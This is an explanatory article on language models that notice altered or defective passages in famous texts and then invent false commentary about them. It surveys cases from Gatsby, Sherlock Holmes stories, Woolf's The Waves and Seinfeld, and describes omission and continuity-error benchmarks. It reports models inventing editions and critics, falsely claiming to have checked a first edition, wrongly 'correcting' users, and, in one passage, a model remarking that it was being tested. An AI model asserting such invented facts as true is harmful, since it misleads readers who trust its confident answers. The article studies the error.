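# When language models spot changes in a famous text and then invent false commentary about them

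## What the error is, and the parts of an answer that can be right or wrong

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to generate new text. The text it learns from usually includes famous books, often in many copies, so a model can sometimes tell when someone has altered a well-known passage. It may then explain the alteration falsely, for instance by naming an edition that never existed or giving the line to the wrong character. Readers have reported a few such answers about real novels.

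In an invented example, a user takes the opening sentence of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* (1813), which says that a rich single man "must be in want of a wife", and replaces "wife" with "lease". The user pastes the altered sentence into a chat and asks whether anything is wrong with it. The model correctly replies that "lease" is wrong and that Austen wrote "wife". It then adds that "lease" first appeared in a Dublin printing of 1814, and that the Victorian critic Josiah Penhallow defended it as a joke about Netherfield Park, the country house that a rich bachelor rents at the start of the novel. The detail about Netherfield is true, but the Dublin printing and Penhallow are made up, and "lease" came from the user's own edit.

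### Four parts of one answer

Such an answer can have four parts. *Detection* is the correct statement that someone has changed the text, or that it is defective. *Localisation* identifies where the change is. *Restoration* gives the original wording at that place. *Commentary* is everything else the model asserts about the change, such as its source, its cause, the history of the editions, the speaker or the significance.

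| Part | What the invented answer asserts | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something is wrong with the sentence | True |
| Localisation | The wrong word is "lease" | True |
| Restoration | Austen wrote "wife" | True |
| Commentary | "Lease" first appeared in a Dublin printing of 1814 | False |
| Commentary | A critic named Penhallow defended it | False |
| Commentary | A rich bachelor rents Netherfield | True |

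Anyone with an ordinary copy of the novel can check the first three parts in a few seconds. The commentary is harder to check, because refuting the claim about the Dublin printing means searching library catalogues and arguing from the lack of any record. A model can also get some parts right and others wrong. It might notice that the sentence has been changed but identify "fortune" as the wrong word, or correctly identify "lease" but give "husband" as the original.

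A single overall grade loses most of this detail. If the grader asks only whether the model found the change, the answer above gets full marks. If every claim must be true, it gets zero, the same as an answer that called the altered sentence flawless. Grading by the share of true claims gives it four out of six, or 67%, but a model that detected and located the change, wrongly gave the original word as "husband", and then stopped would also get 67%, with two out of three. Most readers of Austen would notice the second answer's slip but not the first answer's invented scholarship. A separate false-commentary rate, the share of correct detections that come with at least one false claim about the change, would tell the two answers apart.

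Research on model errors in general also tends to group different errors together. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that most measured one undifferentiated error rate. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty and four said their own work had done so. The audit supports separate marks only by extension, because it deals with different kinds of wrong answer to one question, while the Austen answer mixes right and wrong within one reply. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific passages with errors in them, is closer in form because it marks the position of each error, though it doesn't cover literature.

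Some direct evidence also shows that a model can succeed at a task and explain it incorrectly. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a model choose settings for a compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions, and state why each choice should help. The choices improved performance 72% of the time, but the stated reasons matched the measurements only 41% of the time. When the model tuned the training of neural networks instead, 60% of its actions worked and 90% of its explanations held up. The explanations read equally well in both settings. Both tasks are in engineering, and the paper allows for an error of 10 to 15 percentage points in the scoring of explanations, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often commentary on novels is wrong. They do show that a model's success at a task is a poor guide to the accuracy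 of its explanations, and vice versa.

### How a true statement lends credit to a false one

A reader who knows the novel can check only one part of the Austen answer from memory, the word "wife", and the model got it right. The reader may take this as evidence that the model is reliable on Austen, and so trust the claim about the Dublin printing. That would be sensible with a human scholar, since people who know a text closely tend to know something of its printing history too. With a model the two may have little connection, because its training data contains the famous sentence many times but no printing history for a word the user has just typed in.

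Even the experts who checked a system's answers for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) rarely caught invented citation details, and then only by chance, as when one of them noticed errors in their own name. One reference named a single author correctly but got the rest of the author information wrong, the same pattern as in the Austen example. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) classes fabricated or misattributed sources as "referential errors", which would include the invented critic. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency, warns that users often believe false content because the response sounds confident.

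An experiment described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) suggests how one impression can affect another. Half the students watched an interview in which a college teacher behaved warmly, and half watched one in which he behaved coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, yet most of the first group found them attractive and most of the second found them irritating. The students were judging a person, so the experiment supports the point about texts only by analogy. None of this work measured how far readers trust a model's remarks on an altered novel.

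### Tokens, surprisal and the two places text comes from

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. "Wife" is usually one token, while a rare surname may take several. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The system selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

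s(wₜ) = −log₂ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the token at position t, and the expression after the bar is all the tokens before it. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. In a made-up but realistic example, a model that gave "wife" a probability of 0.99 after "in want of a" would have a surprisal of about 0.01 bits for that word. If it gave "lease" a probability of one in a million, the surprisal would be about 20 bits. A spike that large marks the altered spot and is a plausible basis for detecting the change, but one would still have to show that the model uses it in answering.

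Surprisal measures how expected a token is, not whether a statement is true. "A Dublin printing of 1814" is an ordinary phrase in a sentence about textual history, so its tokens may have low surprisal even though the printing is invented.

The wording in an answer can come from the *training data* or the *context window*. The training data is the text from which the model learned, and a *familiar text* is one that appeared there often enough for the model to have learned much of its wording. The context window is the stretch of tokens that the model can take into account while it generates an answer, including the user's message and the answer so far. In the Austen example, "lease" is in the context window and "wife" comes from training. Unless the user says where "lease" came from, neither source contains that information, and an accurate answer would have to leave the question open.

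### Confabulation

The usual name for filling such a gap, *confabulation*, comes from the study of memory disorders. In the late nineteenth century the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients who made false statements about their past that they believed were correct, which he called "pseudo-reminiscences". According to *Confabulations (I)* (Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues, 2011), later writers, among them Karl Bonhoeffer and Emil Kraepelin, introduced the term *confabulation*. In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished a "confabulation of embarrassment", which covers a gap in memory, from a dream-like kind that arises unprompted. Clinicians now more often speak of provoked and spontaneous confabulation. The medical reference work StatPearls illustrates the provoked kind with a patient who, when a doctor asks for the forty-fourth US president, gives a wrong name instead of saying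 "I don't know".

One patient's case is especially close to the Austen case. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, whose memory was poor after frontal brain damage. Henry correctly reported that he was married and had four children. When asked how long he had been married, he said four months, though it had been 30 years. When asked how he could have four children after four months, he defended his first error with a second, falsely saying that the children were adopted.

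Confabulations often put real material in the wrong context. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a patient, C, who said he had recently married a local girl in Lancaster. He had married long before and was by then separated. A model could likewise cite a genuine edition or a living scholar for a claim that neither supports, and this would be harder to catch than an invention like Penhallow.

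Most confabulations also sound ordinary. In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) cite a patient who told a radiologist that he had only come to the hospital with a friend, but the friend's neurologist had noticed that he had something wrong with him too and sent him for a scan. The radiologist suspected nothing, although the friend did not exist.

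For altered texts, a workable definition of a confabulation is a false statement that fills a gap in the model's knowledge and that the model presents as fact, with no sign of an intent to deceive. "I do not know where 'lease' comes from" is therefore not a confabulation, and neither is a guess that the model labels as a guess. Bortolotti prefers definitions based on lack of evidence, because a person with no access to the facts may still be right by accident. The objection is fair, since a count of false claims will miss lucky guesses, but falsehood is easier to check from outside.

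Computer scientists have given "confabulation" narrower meanings, and two of them nearly contradict each other. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as a random seed. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right target of a cancer drug and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use the word for confident answers that stay wrong under every rephrasing they try. If some rephrasing brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". A model that cited the Dublin printing every time would be confabulating only by the second definition. If it sometimes cited the printing and sometimes replied correctly that no edition has "lease", it would be confabulating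 only by the first. The broader definition above covers both cases.

Healthy people do something similar when they explain their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it. In another study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some without its description of a baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. In both studies people knew what they had chosen or felt but were wrong about the cause. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some people may have denied the effect of position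 to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes their wider conclusion that introspection is untrustworthy, arguing that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. The studies also differ from the Austen case, where the model gives a false history of a book and makes no claim about its own workings.

### Lying, hallucination and the limits of the comparison

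A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and usually makes in order to mislead. Calling the Dublin printing a lie would require evidence that the model had the correct information and produced something else for a purpose. A different answer on a second attempt would not be enough, since inconsistency is common even without an apparent motive. The definition uses the phrase "no sign of an intent" rather than ruling out intent, because the text of an answer is not enough to establish what produced it.

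"Hallucination" is more common than "confabulation" but less precise. In psychiatry, "hallucination" means a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences. In computing, it now covers almost any inaccuracy, including a bad summary of a document. Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, note that many papers use the two words interchangeably, and that both are human analogies borrowed from psychiatry. "Confabulation" still describes the Austen answer better, because it refers specifically to filling a gap.

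The comparison with patients covers little beyond behaviour. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, say that both fill gaps and produce coherent output, but regard the mechanisms as fundamentally different. The patients in Schnider (2013), *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, were disoriented and acted on their false ideas. One, a retired psychiatrist, kept leaving her therapy sessions to see patients she no longer had. Their injuries involved a particular region of the frontal lobes or areas connected with it. A model's false remark about Austen gives no sign of comparable damage, sincere belief or embarrassment. Dalla Barba and La Corte also note that patients confabulate mainly about their own lives and keep most of their general knowledge, whereas the model's error is in general knowledge. Smith and colleagues go further than the evidence allows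 when they liken language models to a left brain hemisphere working without the right and treat this as a guide to future design.

### Three errors that resemble it

A model may miss the change. It might take "lease" for Austen's own word and discuss her satire on the property market. Its remarks would be false because it failed to notice the change, and better detection would prevent them. People also miss such changes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

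A false alarm is a report of a change in a text that nobody has changed. Given the correct sentence, a model might report that "wife" has replaced "fortune" and name the editor responsible. Any account of where the change came from must be false, because there was no change. Tests that use only altered passages cannot reveal this error, and a model that reported a change in every passage would get a perfect detection score on them.

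Finally, a model may misread an intact text. It might accept Austen's sentence as unaltered but attribute it to Mr Bennet, when the narrator speaks it. False commentary can also name the wrong speaker, so the two errors may look identical. The difference is that false commentary follows a real change that the model correctly noticed.

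## Reported cases in novels

A few companies, journalists and readers have given language models novels with altered, inserted or missing words and described the answers. Most wanted to see how much text a model could handle, and none scored detection and commentary separately. Their reports are still the closest thing to direct evidence of the error, and one reproduces the replies at length.

### Altered lines in *The Great Gatsby*

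In May 2023 the AI company Anthropic expanded the context window of its Claude models from 9,000 to 100,000 tokens. To demonstrate this, its staff loaded all of F. Scott Fitzgerald's novel *The Great Gatsby* (1925), about 72,000 tokens, into Claude Instant, a fast, cheap model. They had changed one line to say that the narrator, Nick Carraway, a bond salesman in the original, was "a software engineer that works on machine learning tooling at Anthropic". They asked the model to spot what was different, and it answered correctly in 22 seconds.

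Anthropic published no transcript, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the model also gave Fitzgerald's wording or a story about where the line came from. The test was also easy, because the question made clear that something had changed, and even a reader who had never opened the book could see that a 1920s bond salesman didn't work on machine learning. Changing Carraway's bonds to stocks would have better tested whether the model remembered the novel.

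Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, tried the same novel with a more open question. *GPT4 with RAG vs Claude 2.1 vs Gemini Pro*, a short blog post, gives a second-hand account. The post is undated but advertises Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, published in April 2024, as forthcoming. Mollick added an "iPhone-in-a-box" and a laser lawnmower to the text, uploaded it to three systems and asked, "Anything weird about this text?" GPT-4 failed the test. Claude 2.1 and Google's Gemini Pro did better, but both also made things up.

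This case appears very close to the Austen example, since the models had some success in finding a change planted in a familiar novel but also invented something. The post includes the replies only as images, with a couple of sentences about them, and doesn't specify what the two models invented. They may have made up a history for the lawnmower, which would be false commentary, or reported oddities that were not in the text, which would be false alarms.

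GPT-4 may also have failed for reasons largely unrelated to Fitzgerald's text. Mollick used it with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which splits a document into pieces, searches for those that best match the user's question, and passes only those to the model. The question "Anything weird?" doesn't resemble a passage about a lawnmower, so GPT-4 may never have received the altered lines.

### Film scenes hidden in Sherlock Holmes

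*Vibe Check*, a review that the technology newsletter Every published on 12 August 2025, gives more detail about what the models added. Every's staff hid two film scenes in 900,000 words of Sherlock Holmes stories. They placed a scene from *A Real Pain* (2024), in which two grieving cousins are at an airport, 43% of the way through the text. They placed a scene from *You've Got Mail* (1998), in which Tom Hanks takes all the caviar at a party, at 68%. They then asked three models to find the scenes and analyse them in a single answer.

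All three models found both scenes, and Every judged their analysis accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes gave the wrong title for *A Real Pain*, and in one run Flash called it *Lady Bird*. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to give a title. The Gemini error is a clear instance of false commentary as defined above, since the models found the foreign text and then misidentified its source.

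| Model | Length of answer | Time | Title of *A Real Pain* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 500 words | 41.8 seconds | Declined to name one |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,591 words | 78.0 seconds | Sometimes wrong |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3,372 words | 69.2 seconds | Sometimes wrong |

Flash wrote nearly seven times as much as Claude. Length may have caused the difference, since a longer answer has more room for mistakes, but three models are too few to show it, and even a short answer has room for a title of two or three words. Every itself preferred the Gemini answers for their detail, so a user who rewards detail may also get more invention.

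Every's review doesn't give the number of runs, and the prompt told the models that there were scenes to find. The inserted text also came from films, so the models could notice that an airport scene was out of place without remembering Conan Doyle's wording. They didn't remember *A Real Pain* reliably. The review mentions no mistakes over *You've Got Mail*, perhaps because it is 26 years older and people have had far longer to write about it, though that is only a guess.

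### The missing words in *The Waves*

Every edition of Virginia Woolf's *The Waves* (1931) published in her lifetime has a defective sentence. Neville, one of the novel's six main characters, imagines a speech to his friend Bernard, predicting that Bernard will visit Paris at Easter and return "wearing a black tie some detestable Frenchman whom nobody has ever heard of". A word or phrase is plainly missing after "tie".

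*AI's solutions to a Virginia Woolf mystery* (2026), a web page by Edward Mendelson, a literary scholar at Columbia University, records the replies he got when he asked AI systems for the missing words. He asked eight systems in August 2025 and nine in May 2026. ChatGPT gave him a second answer a few days after its first in May, for a total of 18 replies.

#### The answer in the French translation

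In her diary for February 1937, Woolf mentions a visit from Marguerite Yourcenar, who was translating the novel into French and went through it with her. In Yourcenar's version, *Les Vagues*, published later that year, Bernard returns from Paris "transformé en un odieux Français", transformed into an odious Frenchman. Mendelson argues that only Woolf could have supplied the extra words, and that in English they were probably "and transformed into". He notes that she used "transformed into" in her 1940 biography of the art critic Roger Fry. He concedes that what Woolf told Yourcenar may differ from what she left out when preparing the typescript for the printer six years earlier.

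The argument isn't quite conclusive, because a translator might have mended a broken sentence herself. But the sense is right, since turning into a Frenchman continues Neville's joke. Just before this, he teases Bernard for having been "Tolstoi's young man" and then Byron's, and for perhaps becoming Meredith's next.

Mendelson published this solution in a letter to the *Times Literary Supplement* (TLS) in December 2025. He didn't yet know the answer when he first questioned the systems in August. A good reply then would have confirmed that the first edition lacks the words and admitted that the original was unknown, perhaps with a guess labelled as one.

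#### What the systems replied

Few of the replies came close to that. Some belong in more than one row of the table.

| Kind of reply | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported wording given as fact | ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity, Merlin | ChatGPT (second answer), Gemini, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Merlin, Meta AI, Copilot |
| Invented edition history or evidence | ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok | DeepSeek |
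| Wrong speaker | Gemini | Meta AI |
| Hedged guess | Meta AI, Claude | ChatGPT (first answer) |
| No wording, but a false account of what it meant | None | Claude |
| Correct answer found online | None | Grok |

The invented wording ranged from dull to bizarre. In August, Merlin suggested "with", while DeepSeek suggested "and a beard", which doesn't repair the sentence. In May, Perplexity had Bernard "become engaged to" the Frenchman, and Meta AI gave him "a shirt given you by" the Frenchman. Copilot suggested "and calling yourself". Mendelson ranks this among the most absurd answers, which seems harsh, since it at least has Bernard posing as a Frenchman, which is closer to Yourcenar's meaning than the versions in which he mourns one.

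The systems mostly found the gap (localisation, in the terms used for the Austen example), but only one of the 18 replies filled it correctly (restoration). Fifteen replies put all the missing material between "tie" and "some", where the grammar breaks down. Of the other three, ChatGPT and Grok in August also added words later in the sentence, and Gemini in May put "imitation" after "some".

#### False histories of the text

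Three of the August replies made false claims about the book to support their wording. ChatGPT first gave a "correct, complete sentence" in which the Frenchman is "married to some woman". It then wrote that the 1931 first edition and most authoritative editions have "for some detestable Frenchman". DeepSeek wrote that the first edition had "and a beard" and that later editions changed it. Grok falsely claimed to have checked its version against the first edition.

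The text's real history is strange enough to make such claims believable. Mendelson found two versions of the same cheap paperback, the Wordsworth Classics edition of 2000. One has "for" at this point, and the other has "like" in square brackets. ChatGPT was right that the wording varies between editions but wrong about which edition has "for".

A reader could begin checking DeepSeek's claim about the beard with the scholarly editions that record differences between texts. In *Editions of The Waves?*, a message to a mailing list of Woolf specialists, Mendelson (2025) named five published between 1990 and 1993 and asked whether there were others.

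ChatGPT's first answer in May is harder to judge. It reproduced the printed sentence correctly, gave "like" as the likely correction, and described the text as "famously corrupt", which surprised Mendelson. According to the answer, an editor had once written "like" in the proofs with a question mark, but the American edition didn't adopt it. Mendelson thought the answer fairly reasonable, though he suspected that its remark about what scholars say was a muddled borrowing from an older version of his own web page. According to TLS's *Breaking the Waves*, Columbia University holds some proofs of the novel, but the set that Woolf marked for the British edition is lost. The editor's question mark could therefore be real, but only someone who knows the proofs could tell.

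#### Wrong speakers and wrong explanations

Mendelson didn't ask who was speaking, and the words he pasted in name neither Neville nor Bernard, but several systems named a speaker anyway. DeepSeek correctly named Neville in August, in the same reply as the imaginary beard. Gemini reversed the two men and said that Bernard was predicting Neville's future as a melancholy poet. In May, Meta AI got both the speaker and the target wrong, saying that Bernard was mocking Louis, a third character.

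Claude declined to quote the novel in both May and August, citing copyright. In August it still suggested "and fall in love with" as the likely wording. In May it gave no wording but stated confidently that the missing phrase showed that the tie was a sign of honour or mourning for the Frenchman. The May reply contains no invented quotation, so a checker who looked only for the wrong words would pass it, but its explanation is false if Yourcenar's version is right. Mendelson also faults Claude's August remark about copyright because, he says, the novel is out of copyright everywhere. He may be wrong about the United States, where a book published in 1931 stays protected until the end of 2026 if its owner renewed the copyright.

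At least seven of the 18 replies make a clearly false statement about something other than the wording. This figure doesn't measure how often models spot a change and then invent false commentary, because Mendelson had already detected the changes for the models.

#### Changes between runs

The same system hedged on some occasions and not on others. In August Meta AI offered "like" as the likely answer, which Mendelson found more or less reasonable. In May the same service asserted the gift of a shirt with no hedge. ChatGPT went from a cautious "like" to a confident "round the neck of" within days. One reply from each system is therefore a poor basis for ranking them or judging which has improved.

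By May the solution was online, but only Grok found it, on Mendelson's page about the novel. DeepSeek said that a scan of a printed edition confirmed "for", but of the two pages it linked to, one contradicted this and the other was a quotation on a blog. Perplexity linked to a page that has the sentence as Woolf's publisher printed it, without the engagement. Web access let the models put a real source beside a false claim, and a user who didn't follow the link might take it as support.

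The page's name for the August Claude model, "Sonnet 4.7", must be a mistake. The publication Every was reviewing Claude Sonnet 4 that month, and the programmer Simon Willison still recorded Sonnet 4.6 as a current model in March 2026. Mendelson may have meant Sonnet 4 or the older Sonnet 3.7. His name for the May model, Opus 4.7, doesn't have this problem.

#### How far this is from the core case

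The question "What are the missing words?" probably encouraged invention. It presupposes that words are missing and that somebody knows them, and a system that accepts this will supply some. Mendelson also left out the clauses about Tolstoi and Byron, which are the best clue to the meaning, and turned the rest into a separate sentence.

The defect is also unusual because it has been in the book since 1931 and was not introduced as a test. A model that had memorised the novel perfectly would remember the broken sentence. In the Austen example, the model can compare "lease" with the "wife" it remembers, but for *The Waves* it has almost no intact version to remember, except in French. The replies are good evidence of how systems fill a gap that someone points out, but weak evidence of what they say after spotting a change themselves.

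The nine systems aren't fully independent, since Copilot, Perplexity and Merlin can all run on models built by other companies. Mendelson used ordinary consumer services and could not control their hidden instructions or search settings.

### Invented spells, a stray sentence and scripture

In the Hacker News thread *Claude Opus 4.6* (HellsMaddy, 2026), a user called ck_one described a similar experiment, giving that model the first four Harry Potter novels and asking for every spell. It found 49 of 50. Other users objected that many websites list the spells, and ck_one reported that the model missed only about 15 when it worked from memory. Several people proposed replacing the names with made-up ones. One predicted that this would produce a "confused mishmash" of spells from the file and spells from training.

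AI Fire's *Stop Trusting AI With Your Data. It Doesn't Read, It PRETENDS* (2026), a marketing newsletter, describes an experiment in which unnamed researchers added two invented spells to the books. "Fumbus" makes its target float an inch off the ground, and "Driplo" makes rain fall on one person. Every model reportedly left both out of its list of spells. The newsletter gives no transcripts, so the result is unconfirmed. Even if the account is accurate, the models overlooked the added spells and so had no reason to explain them.

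Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus remarked on an inserted sentence without being asked to look for one. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it* describes a trial from around the model's release in March 2024. Researchers hid one sentence about pizza toppings in a large amount of unrelated text and asked the model about pizza toppings. Alex Albert, who worked at Anthropic, reported that the model seemed to realise it was being tested. It was right about why the sentence was there. However, the surrounding text was not a familiar novel, and a sentence about pizza toppings would stand out in almost any text on other subjects.

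Scripture is a different kind of case because novelists rework it on purpose. In *Suttree*, Cormac McCarthy writes that "the last and the first suffer equally", an echo of Mark 10:31. Cameron (2026), in *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'*, used several language models to find such echoes of the King James Bible across McCarthy's twelve novels. In one part of the process, a model read McCarthy's prose without any Bible text and proposed a verse as the source of a passage. The software then looked up the verse and sent the model a second request to confirm or reject the match.

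The full system recovered 62 of 115 allusions that scholars had already documented, or 54%. It found 75% of direct quotations but only 30% of the cases in which McCarthy had transformed a biblical image. Cameron blames the misses mainly on the automatic search stages rather than on the models' judgement. He also had a model write imitations of McCarthy containing biblical echoes that no critic had discussed, and concludes from the results that the models compare texts and do not just repeat published criticism. This is the most favourable evidence here, and it comes from a setting where the original is easy to look up and the procedure requires looking it up. Another 234 of the system's findings appear in no scholarship that Cameron located, so they may be discoveries or over-readings.

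*Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) cites earlier work in which some models, especially open-source ones, made up Qur'anic verses to justify their answers. That work did not involve altered verses, so it shows only that some models invent verses from a text many readers know by heart.

### "Corrections" of readers who were right

A model can also tell a reader that a true statement about a story is wrong, and then invent details to support the correction. *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a July 2026 blog post by shubhamg, describes about 2,250 requests to Claude models that tested for this. Most of the failures involved television comedies. In the main runs, the models had no web search and had to answer from memory.

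The main example is an episode of *Seinfeld* in which Jerry, who is dating a police officer, takes a lie-detector test over whether he watches the soap opera *Melrose Place*. His friend George tells him, "It's not a lie if you believe it." The blogger described the situation correctly in a hasty, misspelt message. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly replied that the character was George, invented a police-officer girlfriend for him called Gwen, and attributed George's famous line to Jerry. When shubhamg sent the same message 30 times, the model wrongly corrected it in 19 replies (63%). When asked directly who takes the test, it answered wrongly once in 180 tries.

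The blogger thinks the false version comes out more easily because George is the show's habitual liar, and it fits him better than the true one. This is a guess based on the answers, and other models made different substitutions. Claude Sonnet 5 moved the story to Elaine or Kramer and placed it in real but unrelated episodes.

The newer Claude Opus 5 wrongly corrected the same message in only 2 of 30 tries. Even when it agreed that Jerry took the test, it often made up a name for the police officer, such as Celia, Gretchen or Gail. The script calls her Cathy Tierney. As in the Austen answer, the central fact was right and the surrounding details were wrong, but here no alteration had prompted the errors.

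In another run, the blogger planted a small mistake in an otherwise correct message. With five well-established facts, Opus 4.8 caught the mistake nearly every time. With the *Seinfeld* episode, which it recalled poorly, it caught the mistake in one of eight tries and wrongly corrected the true part of the message in five.

These rates depend heavily on one scene and come from one company's models. Claude models also did most of the grading, with spot checks by the blogger, who had abandoned an automatic grader after it produced about ten false findings. The results concern a reader's description of a story, whereas a model shown an altered text is given the wording itself.

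One item in the study involves a novel and a real error. The blogger gave a false account of who breaks the White Witch's wand in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. The model correctly rejected it, but in three of five tries it also denied that anyone breaks the wand. In *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe* (1950), Edmund smashes it with his sword.

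## Controlled tests of whether models find changes in a text

Readers who caught models inventing things about novels mostly tried only a few passages, and they rarely included an unaltered one to see whether the model would find fault with that too. Researchers who plant changes in a text know where each one is, so they can count how many a model finds and how many it reports that aren't there. Three such tests are relevant to altered literature. They use poems with missing lines, short stories with planted contradictions, and imitations of Cormac McCarthy that contain reworked phrases from the King James Bible.

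### Poems with missing lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a poem, then a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. They took the poems from a collection of old verse, shortened each one to between 100 and 1,000 lines, and removed about a tenth of those. One copy omits the line "To me, I give these weedy rhymes" between "And so, to you, who always were" and "In memory of early times". In the prompt, they described the copy as a student's recitation and told the model to list the missing lines and "nothing else".

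A line counts only if the model reproduces it exactly. The score, known as F1, combines precision P, the share of the listed lines that really were missing, with recall R, the share of the missing lines that the model listed:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall alone would be easy to cheat, because a model could include every missing line by copying out the whole poem. If a tenth of the lines were missing, that answer would have 100% recall but 10% precision, giving an F1 of 18%.

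| Model | F1 on poems |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% |
| o3-mini, with reasoning | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9% |

Reasoning, meaning text that the model writes for its own use before it answers, raised Gemini's score by eight points but didn't help Claude. Across the whole benchmark, which also includes number sequences and computer code, Gemini's reasoning averaged 5.7 times the length of the original document. Fu and colleagues suspect that models were rebuilding the document to compare it. They point out that a short program could do the same job perfectly.

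Of the four parts of an answer, the test scores localisation and restoration together, since a model that copies out the right line has done both. It barely tests detection, because the prompt suggests that lines are missing and the benchmark has no intact copies. It doesn't test commentary, because the instructions don't allow models to explain the gap.

No scores for 2026 models seem to have appeared. The project's website, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still had 2025 models at the top of its leaderboard in June 2026. A benchmark tracker, Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, lists a poetry score of 98.63% from May 2026, but it is for the old Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pipeline whose label suggests that the model wrote code. If the code compared the texts, the score is little evidence of what the model notices by itself. The low scores in the table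 therefore come from models that are now well out of date.

### Why a missing line is hard to find

Models found added lines much more easily than missing ones. Fu and colleagues inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset into the poems, at the same rate as they had removed lines before. The three models they tested scored close to 99.5% on the added lines, but averaged 45.5% on missing lines. The comparison is a little unfair, because a line from Harry Potter would stand out in most old verse even without the original. Lines from another poem by the same author would have been a better control.

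The proposed explanation concerns *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer, the design behind most language models, draws on earlier text. Each token has a *key*, a list of numbers for other tokens to match against. When the model processes token i, it computes a *query* qᵢ and gives each available token j a weight that depends on how well the key kⱼ matches it:

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

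Here d is the length of the lists, and the sum in the denominator makes the weights add up to one. A line missing from the copy has no tokens there, so it has no keys. Fu and colleagues tested the idea by marking every gap with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 73.5% to 87.4%, Llama 4 Maverick's from 32.8% to 60.7%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 30.2% to 50.4%.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that check clinical notes, treats this result as confirmation of the attention hypothesis. Fu and colleagues call it only initial evidence. The marker gives the model a token to attend to, but it also shows where every gap is, which is part of the answer, so scores might have risen for that reason alone. The missing line also does have keys, because it appears in the complete poem earlier in the prompt. A model could look for a match in the copy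 for each line of the original, and the hard part would be detecting that a line has no match, since the attention weights must add up to one even then. GPT-4.1 mini still scored only about half marks with every gap marked, so noticing the gaps can't have been its only problem.

Scores on poems also fell as the text got longer and when fewer lines were missing. Both results suggest that a model would be less likely to spot one altered line in a novel. Fu and colleagues suggest that the number of missing lines matters because removing many lines leaves long unbroken gaps, which a model can fill in a single run, whereas scattered gaps keep interrupting it.

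### Contradictions planted in short stories

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, took the original off the page. They gave models a short story and asked whether it contained a continuity error, meaning a statement that conflicts with the rest of the story. If F is the set of propositions that are true in a story f, then a proposition φ is a continuity error when the others imply its opposite:

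isTrue(f, F \ {φ}) ⟹ isTrue(f, ¬φ)

Their illustration is Dr Watson's war wound. The opening of the story puts it in his left arm, and the altered later part moves it to his knee. (Conan Doyle made much the same slip himself.) The researchers produced such errors in six steps:

1. A language model divides the story into three acts and lists the facts that the first act establishes about the characters and setting.
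2. The model rates how much each fact matters to the later plot. The researchers keep only facts of middling importance, since reversing a trivial one may change nothing and reversing a central one may wreck the story.
3. A model rewrites the whole story as if the chosen fact were false.
4. The researchers join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. A model looks at the changed lines, which the researchers have marked for it, and judges whether they contradict the opening. The story goes forward only if the model says yes in at least four tries out of five.
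6. At least three people check each story, and a majority must agree that the error is real.

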